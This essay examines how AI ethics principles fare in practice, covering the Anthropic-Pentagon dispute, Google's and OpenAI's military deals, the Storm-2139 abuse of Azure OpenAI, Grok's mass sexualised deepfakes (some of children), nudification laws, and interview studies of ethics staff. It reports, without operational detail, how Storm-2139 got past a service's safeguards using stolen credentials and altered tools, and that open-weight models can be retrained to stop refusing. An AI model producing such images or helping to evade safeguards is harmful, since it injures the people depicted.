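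The judges disagreed about the Constitution, but their rulings cover different measures. Lin ruled against the designation under the first law and the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's ruling allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own information systems and stop contractors from putting it there. Neither court required the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A group of former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

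### What the refusal cost Anthropic

The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the California court that if all the measures stood, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. It estimated that its 2026 revenue could fall by several billion dollars. Anthropic had reason to estimate high because it was suing over these losses. Lin's injunction limited the immediate damage.

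In September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that xAI's and OpenAI's chatbots had joined Google's on GenAI.mil at the end of August. As with facial recognition, the customer could still get the technology from other companies after one refused.

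Other parts of the government remained interested. News reports cited by Lin indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos in April. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* reported that Google was investing up to $40 billion in Anthropic while taking on the kind of work Anthropic had refused.

### OpenAI's deal and apology

OpenAI had said publicly that it supported Anthropic's red lines. Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, which allowed "all lawful use" of its models. It said the agreement was still compatible with limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei, who led a competitor and so was not a neutral judge, called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

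Because OpenAI published only part of its contract, it is difficult to tell how these commitments fit together. If a form of surveillance is lawful but crosses a red line, whether the contract allows it depends on which clause takes priority. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Nolan that the contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use the models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, but that other passages might undermine the guarantee.

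OpenAI's staff protested against its Pentagon deal, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and promised to renegotiate parts of it. By late April OpenAI had an amended agreement with red lines on domestic surveillance, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The backlash probably improved the agreement's wording, but OpenAI continued to supply the Pentagon.

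### Google leaves a drone contest

Google entered a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for technology that would let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. The software would turn a spoken word such as "left" into instructions for the drones. Google advanced in the contest, then told the government on 11 February 2026 that it was withdrawing.

Google's official reason for leaving the contest was a lack of "resourcing". The Next Web reported that Bloomberg had reviewed records indicating that the decision followed an internal ethics review. If so, Google's reviewers could still influence a military project a year after the company removed the weapons exclusion from its principles. The work was legal, and Google left before any public outcry. But the records do not establish that Google would have stayed without the review, and it may also have been short of engineers. Leaving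 the contest was also easier than leaving a contract would have been, because Google owed the Pentagon nothing and had no guaranteed revenue to lose.

### Google's classified agreement

On 27 April more than 580 Google employees, including more than 20 directors and vice-presidents, published a letter urging Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to refuse classified military work. A third of them withheld their names for fear of retaliation. The signatories argued that Google could not see how the Pentagon used its models on classified networks, so refusing such work was "the only way to guarantee" that the company did not become associated with harmful uses.

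News came the next day of a signed agreement that gives the Pentagon access to Google's Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". An early report suggested that the agreement had no language on Anthropic's two concerns, but The Next Web later quoted a clause that mentions both. The table compares the agreement with the Anthropic terms that the Pentagon rejected and with what is known of OpenAI's contract.

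| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Uses allowed by Anthropic's policy | All lawful use | Any lawful government purpose |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Prohibited | Some kinds apparently prohibited | "Should not be used for" it |
| Autonomous weapons | Lethal autonomous warfare prohibited | Reported limit on weapons without human oversight | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
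| Safety filters | Claude Gov's monitoring could not block a request | No known duty to change them on request | Google must adjust them at the government's request |

### "Should not be used for"

If the Pentagon broke an outright ban, it would be in breach of contract, and the supplier could end the agreement or demand that the Pentagon stop. Google's clause is much weaker. Legal experts told Nolan that it places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. It advises against certain uses in a contract that otherwise permits any lawful use.

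In the clause, Google advises against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but "appropriate" is left undefined. It is also unclear whether the condition applies to surveillance or only to weapons. If it applies to both, the Pentagon could conduct mass surveillance under an official's supervision and still be following Google's advice.

Even a ban is hard to enforce on a classified network. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or block a forbidden use, so it would probably have learned of a breach only from a leak or a whistleblower. Microsoft was in a similar position when journalists reported how an Israeli military unit was using its cloud, but it could at least point to a rule that its customer had broken. If a newspaper revealed that the Pentagon was using Gemini for lawful mass surveillance, Google could complain that the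 Pentagon had ignored its advice, but it would have much weaker grounds for cutting off the service.

The terms on safety filters may have more effect in practice, because a model that refuses certain requests limits its user even if the contract does not. According to Bullock, Google must remove safeguards that prevent the government from doing something lawful. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that the company "affirms it can't veto usage", so Google also gave up the power to object to a particular lawful use.

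### Google's defence and its critics inside

Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to. The agreement provides access to general-purpose models and does not commit the company to building a particular weapon, which may be how Google distinguished this deal from the drone contest. The distinction has some merit, since most military work with such models could be ordinary tasks like summarising documents. But the Pentagon also plans missions and selects targets on classified networks, where a general-purpose model can help with a strike without Google's knowledge.

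Google could also argue that refusing would achieve little and might bring legal and commercial trouble, since OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms. Anthropic's experience made that risk credible. The comparison with OpenAI helps Google less, because outside experts judged, on the available evidence, that Google's terms were weaker than OpenAI's.

*Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes Turner's two months of trying to stop the deal. He proposed a framework of red lines and oversight for government AI contracts, but says it was never evaluated. He also appealed to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. According to Turner, senior managers insisted that Google wouldn't give in, and it then signed quietly. He reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, maintained that Google's AI principles "haven't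 changed". The 2018 version excluded weapons, but the 2025 version rules out no application, so the deal may well be consistent with it.

The letter eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the deal, because Google had never clearly told staff about the negotiations or the signing. Turner left the company, and the BBC reported resignations in October.

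### The Pentagon's own rules

Because the contracts place few limits on use, much depends on how the Pentagon supervises its AI. The department has had its own AI ethics principles since 2020, and in 2022 it adopted a plan with 64 lines of work to put them into practice, which is much the same task the companies face. However, the US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the department's January 2026 strategy also tied "Responsible AI" to models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

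The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published that report on 14 October. It surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. In four cases, respondents said that no requirements for their project matched the department's Responsible AI tenets, and in three they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The projects included target recognition, according to Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

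Ten selected projects cannot represent the 378 that the department had reported by February. The staffing problem, however, affects the whole department. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. The GAO recommended that the department address its shortage of responsible AI staff and clarify the duties of the internal forum that discusses responsible AI problems.

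In August 2025, the department made its chief AI office, which is meant to apply the Pentagon's own limits on AI use, report to the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael held that post when he negotiated with Anthropic, so he was supervising that office while pressing suppliers to remove their limits. A project could also ignore the Pentagon's Responsible AI tenets without breaching an "any lawful use" clause, as long as it broke no law.

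### What decided each outcome

Anthropic's red lines were specific and already in force when the dispute began, so its executives could not easily claim that the new terms complied with them. The case is also strong evidence that a principle changed a decision. The refusal was expensive, accepting the terms would have been legal, competitors went ahead, and Amodei gave the Pentagon his reasons in private emails before the dispute became public. Michael accused the company of using the negotiations for public relations. Its stand may have impressed some customers and potential recruits, but that alone probably would not have justified risking billions of dollars in revenue.

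A written red line only held if leaders were willing to lose the contract over it. OpenAI had endorsed the same limits as Anthropic, yet it signed with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The Pentagon needed other suppliers for its classified networks, which gave competitors a commercial reason to step in. OpenAI later changed some of the terms under pressure from customers and staff.

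Google's leaders went ahead despite a letter signed by some of their directors and vice-presidents. In 2018, about 4,000 employees had opposed a single contract. Nolan's sources said that by 2026, layoffs and tighter control of internal discussion had weakened the staff's position. Employees also no longer had a weapons clause to cite.

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic probably influenced the companies that negotiated later, though neither OpenAI nor Google has published records that would confirm this. Google left the drone contest in February, giving an uncontroversial reason, and was not punished. Anthropic explained its refusal in public, and Lin concluded that the government had punished it mainly for that. A supplier comparing the two cases might decide that it is safer to refuse quietly, which would make it even harder for outsiders to learn when a company's principles had changed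 a decision.

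## Sexual deepfakes and people who ignore company rules

Most large AI companies prohibit sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of a real person naked or in a sexual act, made without that person's consent. The Pentagon negotiated with Anthropic when it wanted different rules, but a malicious person who wants to make a sexual deepfake has no reason to negotiate and can ignore the prohibition.

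Critics object that principles bind only the people who accept them, and that these people were the least likely to cause trouble. A company can apply its principles to its own staff and its usage policy to customers who want to keep their accounts, but neither will persuade someone who intends to do harm.

The objection is correct about persuasion. But a malicious actor also needs a tool, and a company may control who can use its tool and what it will produce. That control is greatest when the AI runs on the company's own servers and the company tries to prevent abuse. Running the AI on company servers doesn't help if the company allows the abuse or does little to stop it. When someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, no company supervises them.

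### Storm-2139

In July 2024 Microsoft discovered that outsiders were abusing its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives business customers access to OpenAI's models, including an image generator. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, had found customers' credentials exposed online and used them to get into the accounts. Its members altered what the service would do and resold access, with instructions for making prohibited content such as sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators (who wrote the tools), providers (who adapted and sold them) and users (who made the images).

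Microsoft revoked the group's access and strengthened its security, according to the news site teiss. In December 2024 it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Akin's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* explains that the case stayed secret until mid-January. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It was preparing to refer the network to the police in several countries.

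The group took the credentials of customers who had agreed to Microsoft's terms, and its conduct violated the company's usage policy. Microsoft did not have to rely on that policy in court. The company's proposed *Amended Complaint* cites federal laws on computer fraud, copyright and trademarks, which apply even to people who have never agreed to a company's terms.

After the seizure, people on the group's channels speculated about who the defendants were and blamed one another. Some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft took this as a sign that the lawsuit had disrupted the network and would deter its members. That may be right, but the company gave no count of images or buyers before and after. teiss reports evidence that the group also targeted OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google, so the group's customers may have had other services to use.

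Microsoft would probably have acted against stolen credentials even without AI ethics principles, because the thefts harmed paying customers. Its principles more likely mattered earlier, when it decided which images its service would refuse to make. Because of those safeguards, the group needed specialised tools to get the images, and an ordinary user had to find a seller. These extra steps did not stop the abuse, but they made it harder and left evidence that Microsoft could use in court.

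### What misuse reports leave out

Much of what outsiders know about malicious use of commercial AI comes from reports like this one. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish reports on misuse they have found and accounts they have banned. These reports are useful for learning how abuse works but are poor evidence of how common it is. A company that bans twice as many accounts as the year before may be facing more abuse or may have become better at finding it.

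Even in a case as well documented as Storm-2139, the size of the abuse is unclear. One person who emailed Microsoft's lawyers claimed that a service used by the network had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft did not confirm the number, and the person may have been a member trying to blame someone else.

Some kinds of misuse are also easier to detect than others. Customers may notice when a stranger uses their account, but someone who opens their own account and makes a few images that slip past the filters may never appear in a report. Companies rarely know what people do after a ban, such as whether they open a new account or switch to another product. A company could estimate how much abuse it misses by having outside testers attempt prohibited requests. It could then publish how many requests succeeded and how many of the testers' accounts it caught.

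### The Grok images

xAI's chatbot Grok answers users publicly on X, Elon Musk's social network. In late December 2025, users began asking it to alter photographs of real people, often to put them in bikinis or sexual poses. They needed only a picture and a short request. Grok then posted the result where anyone could see it, including the person in the photograph.

Because the images were public, outsiders could count them. The New York Times (2026) found that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that at least 41 per cent, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised imagery of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, studied a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised and that 23,000 of those depicted children,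 according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

The two totals differ partly because they cover different kinds of images. The CCDH included images of men and children, and classed an image as sexualised if it showed a sexual position, bodily fluids, or revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear (The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*). It did not look at the original photographs or the prompts, or establish whether the people shown had consented (Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*). Some users had presumably edited pictures of themselves.

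The estimate for children implies that about 100 of the 20,000 sampled images showed a child. With so few, the true figure could be about a fifth higher or lower by chance. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, a firmer claim than the sample supports. The CCDH's category was also broader than most legal definitions of such material. But even a much lower figure would mean that Grok had made thousands of sexualised images of children in under two weeks.

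### xAI's rules before and after

xAI was not short of a written rule. Its acceptable use policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. But the company had released a product that made many such images on request, which is a clear case of policy-practice decoupling. Musk joined in at first by reposting pictures of himself and others, including Bill Gates, in bikinis.

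In early January X warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The warning placed responsibility on users, many of whom did behave badly, but xAI ran the model and could refuse their requests. X limited the image feature to paying users on 8 and 9 January and restricted it further on 14 January. Nothing suggests that X could not have set these limits before the launch.

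The restrictions had gaps. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app still undressed people in photographs after X acted. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit material still on the platform.

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok. The British communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation in January and can fine X up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. The European Commission and the British and Irish data protection authorities also opened formal investigations, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The regulators have moved much more slowly than the images spread, and Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its investigation in October. Vergnolle argues that the EU's Digital Services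 Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, should have helped prevent the scandal, and treats the Commission's case as a test of whether the EU can enforce its existing rules.

The objection about malicious actors explains little of what happened with Grok. Storm-2139's customers had to find a seller and use special tools, while Grok's users only had to type a sentence. Many of them would probably have given up if Grok had refused, because they were following a trend and had no plan to hurt anyone. Safeguards can prevent much of this casual abuse even if a determined person gets around them.

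### Nudification apps and downloaded models

A nudification app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Abuse is the app's purpose, so its seller has no interest in principles that prohibit it. Another company's principles could still matter if the app depends on its servers, because that company can close the app's account. An app maker can avoid this risk by using an open-weight model.

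The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. The developer may attach a licence that prohibits sexual deepfakes. But once the model runs on someone else's computer, the developer cannot see requests, apply the filters it runs on its own servers, or suspend the user. A person with some technical skill can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The developer could sue over a breach of the licence, but it would first have to discover the breach and identify who was responsible.

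The developer's principles can therefore have most of their effect before release, when the developer can remove sexual images from the training data, test what the model produces, or decide not to publish the weights. Google's reviewers withheld a voice-imitation model for this kind of reason. Withholding a model also prevents researchers and small companies from studying and adapting it. It achieves less if another developer has already released something similar, since nobody can recall the copies.

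Sellers of nudification apps still have to reach customers. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, users often find the apps through app stores and can also find them through search engines. Apple and Google can remove an app from their stores even if they have no connection to the model it uses. Their rules may therefore restrict these apps more effectively than the model developer's licence does, although sellers can still offer the tool on a website.

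### What the law added

Two new laws apply to people and companies that never adopted any principles. In the United States, the Take It Down Act mainly covers publishing sexual images, while the European Union's ban, part of its 2026 amendment to the AI Act, covers the AI systems that make them.

| | US Take It Down Act | EU ban |
|---|---|---|
| What it prohibits | Knowingly publishing intimate images of a person without consent, whether real or AI-made, and threatening to do so | Supplying or using AI to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material |
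| When it took effect | Crimes: 19 May 2025; platforms' duties: 19 May 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| What companies must do | Platforms must remove an image and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request | AI providers must not sell tools made for this purpose, and must put reasonable safeguards on others that could foreseeably be used for it |
| Maximum penalty | Two years in prison for publishing images of adults, three for minors; $53,088 per violation for platforms | €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover |

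American criminal law treats sexual deepfakes the same way whichever tool made them. Someone who makes one with a downloaded model and posts it can go to prison, even though no AI company could have closed their account. Threatening to publish a deepfake can bring up to 18 months in prison if it shows an adult and 30 months if it shows a minor, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* lists exceptions, including good-faith reports to the police and publication for legitimate medical or scientific purposes.

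The duties on platforms apply to social media, messaging services, and image and video sharing sites. When the duties took effect, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, opened a website where people can report platforms that fail to remove images (FTC, 2026). It also sent warning letters to a dozen websites, Newsroom America reported. In June the US Justice Department seized several websites that had published fake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026).

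The Act has three large gaps. According to the privacy association IAPP, the crime is "knowingly publishing" an image, so the Act does not cover a person who makes a deepfake of an adult and shows it to nobody. It also does not prohibit selling software for making deepfakes. Finally, platforms have to remove an image only after someone has found it and sent a valid request, and by then other people may have seen it. Platforms must also look for identical copies, but a cropped or altered version may need a new request.

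Minnesota went further and banned nudification technology itself. xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law as unconstitutional. The technology writer Masnick (2026) condemned both the apps and Grok's images but agreed with xAI about the law, which he thought was so broad that it violated the constitutional protection of free speech.

### How the EU ban works

The EU's ban is narrower. An app that exists to make fake nudes is illegal because of its purpose. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans a general image generator only if it can produce the prohibited images as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A provider that tests its product, blocks such requests and corrects failures can therefore comply even if someone occasionally gets past the filters.

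*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which give the legislature's reasons, list possible safeguards such as cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Careful companies were already using many of these voluntarily. The ban makes them a legal duty for competitors that had chosen not to use them, and the fine is large enough to affect a company that does not care about its reputation.

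The ban on images of adults would not have covered many of the Grok bikini pictures that helped bring it about. It applies only if a realistic image shows intimate parts, such as genitals or exposed breasts, or sexually explicit activity. The recitals exclude partly nude pictures in which intimate parts stay hidden. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban. EU governments added one in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* links the ban to the outrage over Grok.

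The test is harder to apply to open-weight models. A developer that publishes one has to consider safeguards before release, and under the recitals, what it must fix later depends partly on how it distributes the model. If a user removes the safeguards by retraining the model, the developer can argue that this was a significant technical modification. Neither the ban nor its recitals define how much work counts as "significant". The Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

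The ban also applies to "deployers" who use an AI system to make the prohibited images, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. A private person who makes a deepfake of a neighbour may therefore fall outside the ban and be subject only to national criminal law.

On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were keeping nudification apps off their services. National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban itself, and victims can complain to them or go to court.

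### Where a company still has a choice

A company's decisions about a product can affect malicious users even if they don't agree with them. For example, reviewers of a planned photo-editing tool can ask whether it needs to change the clothing of real people. If the company wants to offer virtual fitting rooms, the reviewers can require the tool to block nudity and refuse pictures that appear to show children, and have testers try to defeat both measures before launch. They can also insist on staff to handle complaints and suspend abusive accounts.

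Decisions to restrict image generators have drawbacks, which is why a company may need a principle to make them. Google employees complained when the company blocked images of people in its early image generators. A strict filter also refuses some harmless requests, a drawback Microsoft accepted with its image generator. xAI released Grok's image tool with few limits, and its written policy did not stop people from using the tool to make sexual deepfakes. If Grok had refused to undress people from the start, anyone determined to make such images could still have used a nudification app, but they would have had to look for one, and Grok would not have posted the images publicly under the victims' own photographs.

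A company's principles have no effect on an app built with someone else's model. The company also cannot arrest the person who made an image, or remove the image from a website it does not own. Microsoft needed a court order to seize a single site, and it could only refer the people behind Storm-2139 to the police.

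## Studies of ethics work and public commitments across companies

The cases described so far come from a handful of very large companies, and most became public through a leak, a protest or a company announcement. To find out how typical these cases are, researchers have interviewed and surveyed people who do ethics work or build software at many companies. Other researchers have scored companies on how well their published practices match their promises.

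### How ethics staff make their work routine

Ahlawat and colleagues held their 26 interviews between February and July 2023, with people in the United States who did AI ethics work or had done it within the past three years. The interviewees came from eight companies, five that sold mainly to other businesses and three that ran social media platforms. Most were engineers or product and project managers. Several lost their jobs shortly before or after the interviews.

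Many people working on AI ethics in companies had no product of their own, so they had to find product teams willing to work with them. They got to know product managers, ran workshops, and tried out ideas on small products where a change was easy to make. A successful pilot gave them something to show other teams.

The next step was to make this help part of normal procedure. At one company, the review before release was optional at first, and ethics staff were "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part. It became compulsory once senior managers backed it. Product teams accepted such reviews more readily when the reviews ran alongside existing checks on privacy, security and accessibility.

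Ethics staff also built measurements into tools that engineers already used, such as an A/B testing platform, which shows different versions of a feature to different users and compares the results. An engineer could then see in one place whether a change increased use of the product and whether it made the product less fair.

Engineers could still see a poor fairness result and do nothing about it. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had much more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it, because a fix may delay a launch or remove a feature. One applied scientist, brought in before a major launch, was told that the team had three months: "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." That company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures but had not given its ethics staff the power to delay a launch.

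Some disputes ended in compromise. One ethics team wanted to restrict sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product because people might misuse them. The product team kept the feature, which it saw as a selling point, but followed the more cautious advice on other parts of the system. Product teams also tended to prefer quick fixes. One company introduced a list of blocked terms before some public demonstrations, and the list broke its other systems.

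Several interviewees thought that product managers should make the final decision. One disliked seeing teams compromise on ethics to move faster, but accepted that someone also had to consider cost and the benefits to users. This view is reasonable, since a reviewer who answers only for risks has little reason to approve anything new. Leaving the decision to product managers works less well when their goals don't include preventing harm.

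### Minimum viable ethics

Software companies often start with a "minimum viable product", the simplest version that people can use. Ahlawat and colleagues coined the term "minimum viable ethics" for the ethics work that gets done at these companies. It consists of narrow measures that satisfy a regulator, improve the product or deal with a public relations crisis.

Legal arguments worked best for persuading product teams. These teams typically have goals for the next few weeks or months, whereas the harm an ethics specialist warns about may never happen. If a fix prevents the harm, the team has no visible result. A law makes the risk concrete because a regulator can penalise the company. One interviewee said that a single lawyer who calls something a legal requirement can override any number of unhappy executives.

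Arguments that ethics work would improve the product succeeded because the work would help a team reach a goal it already had. Ethics staff at social media companies, for example, looked for fairness measures that would also keep people on the platform.

A concern with neither a legal nor a commercial argument behind it was unlikely to be acted on. One engineer wanted to promote better local content to encourage people to take part in civic life, but the product team was sceptical because this "little sliver of content" would not "move their top line goals". A product manager who worked on fairness said that when there is no near-term legal risk and a fix would make the product perform worse, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Google Cloud's refusal to build credit-scoring tools looks unusual by comparison.

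Relying on the arguments that persuade a company can also change what its ethics staff do. One interviewee had worked on explaining AI decisions to users until the team switched to legal compliance, and felt that the team now served the business more than the people using its products. Reducing a company's risk can also cause harm. A company that blocks or alters outputs containing certain identity terms avoids embarrassing results, but it may also make the groups those terms describe invisible in its product.

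### The personal cost of raising a concern

An earlier study, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020), describes ethics work with even less support, based on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. More than half worked on their projects alone, and 11 did so in their own time, outside their official jobs. Most organisations acted only under pressure from the press or regulators. Some staff used that pressure by asking in meetings what would happen if the investigative news organisation ProPublica found out about a problem.

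Only five of the 26 people interviewed in 2023 were contractors or volunteers. That may mean companies had begun to take the work more seriously, but the two studies recruited people differently, so the comparison is weak evidence of a trend.

Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed how a company could improve. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from ordinary employees to board members, to be able to veto an AI system, whatever the other considerations. Their support is unsurprising, since the participants were already interested in responsible AI. A veto would give ethics staff the authority they lack, but a company might respond by sending fewer cases to anyone who could use it.

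Without a veto, an employee who wants to stop a launch may have to risk their career. Ali and colleagues interviewed a man who had started his company's AI ethics work and left because he expected that he would one day have to blow the whistle on a product without protection. Other interviewees pointed out that promotions depended on product metrics and launch dates, so time spent on ethics could hold back a career.

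Interviewees said the pressure was often worse for people from marginalised groups, who tended to be the most committed to the work. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning. Reorganisations were frequent, and one intern had three managers in three months. These changes made the work harder for all ethics staff, because they depended on personal relationships with product teams.

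Ali and colleagues also spoke to a few people outside ethics teams. A director at a large technology company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because the company was well managed and such problems rarely came up. Academics had publicly criticised that company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers then contacted ten product managers they knew at big technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six replies are too few to estimate how common this is.

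### Do engineers lack knowledge or power?

Most software engineers have no formal ethics role. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 of them in 2022 and interviewed 21. They asked, without defining ethics, whether people had ever had ethical concerns about software they were asked to work on. The most common concerns were about military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

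Engineers found a concern harder to resolve when it threatened more of the company's business. One reported a possible safety fault in a simulation of construction cranes. Several serious crane accidents had made the company eager to investigate, and it found a data entry error. Another worked on fraud prevention at a payday lender and objected to the lending itself. He saw no point in raising this, because "you're actually asking to shut down the business".

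Even engineers in fairly strong positions often could not get their concerns resolved. Some needed the income or depended on the job to stay in the country, and others faced a hostile workplace culture or incentives that favoured the product. Widder and colleagues concluded that companies and researchers had focused too much on helping engineers spot problems and too little on giving them the power to act.

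AI ethics principles may not address the larger concerns, such as whether to build a system for a particular client. Stack Overflow's *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (2022), an essay based on personal experience, observes that companies often apply their principles while engineers are building a system, long after someone senior has agreed to the work. Google's 2018 exclusions and Anthropic's red lines were meant to govern that earlier decision, which may be one reason they led to much bigger conflicts than a fairness test does.

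Other research emphasises what engineers know. Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, asked 99 AI practitioners and legal professionals in 20 countries about obstacles identified in earlier research. About 82 per cent agreed that a lack of ethical knowledge was a problem, and 70 per cent agreed that a lack of legal frameworks was. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on 40 interviews, found that developers had some authority to intervene but often did not realise how many ethical decisions they were making.

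These findings are compatible because the researchers asked different people. Widder's team sought out engineers who had already noticed a problem. An engineer who never notices one will not find out whether they have the power to fix it. Better training could help engineers notice problems, but it would not have helped the engineer at the payday lender.

### Smaller organisations and newer surveys

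The same gap between principles and daily work appears outside the largest companies. For *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (2021), Lu, Zhu and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at a research institute. Project teams there often assessed ethical risk once and then forgot about it, even when the system would keep learning from new data. Microsoft tries to prevent this by requiring teams to update their Impact Assessments every year. The institute's teams also tended to state ethical goals as general project aims and turned few of them into testable requirements.

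For *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), Murali Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues interviewed seven practitioners, some at firms with only ten employees, and surveyed 51. They found that software teams were not putting existing ethical guidelines into practice well enough and lacked resources to help them do so. The sample was small and came partly from the researchers' own contacts.

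Researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo published a larger survey of 421 developers in January 2026. More than half had at some point regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). Such regrets therefore seem common in the profession, but the survey provides little evidence about AI ethics principles, because developers can regret a project whether or not their company has any.

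### What the interviews can establish

People who agree to be interviewed about ethics at work are not a random sample. Those who left a company in frustration may be more willing to talk than those who are content, while confidentiality agreements keep others silent. Current employees may also describe their own work too favourably. Some of these biases make companies look better than they are and others make them look worse, so the overall effect is hard to judge.

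Researchers recruited many of their interviewees through other interviewees. The field is small and the interviews are anonymous, so the same person could have spoken to more than one team. Agreement between the studies is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than it appears.

Many of the ethics staff who spoke to Ahlawat and colleagues admitted that they knew little about how product teams reached their final decisions. A manager may have rejected a recommendation for a good reason that nobody explained to them.

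Interviews can still show how a process fails. The account of the scientist with three months to go is good evidence that a company can have a formal review and give its reviewers little power, but one account cannot show how often this happens. The findings on launch pressure are the most convincing, because researchers heard about it from engineers, managers and ethics staff at many companies over several years. The conflicts at Google and Microsoft over Bard and Bing Image Creator were probably not exceptional, at least among large American companies.

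### Scoring the White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what all 16 had done. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models.

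Two researchers independently answered every question for every company. They agreed 76 per cent of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The researchers used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. A company got no point if the researchers could not find enough public evidence, even if it was keeping its promise in private.

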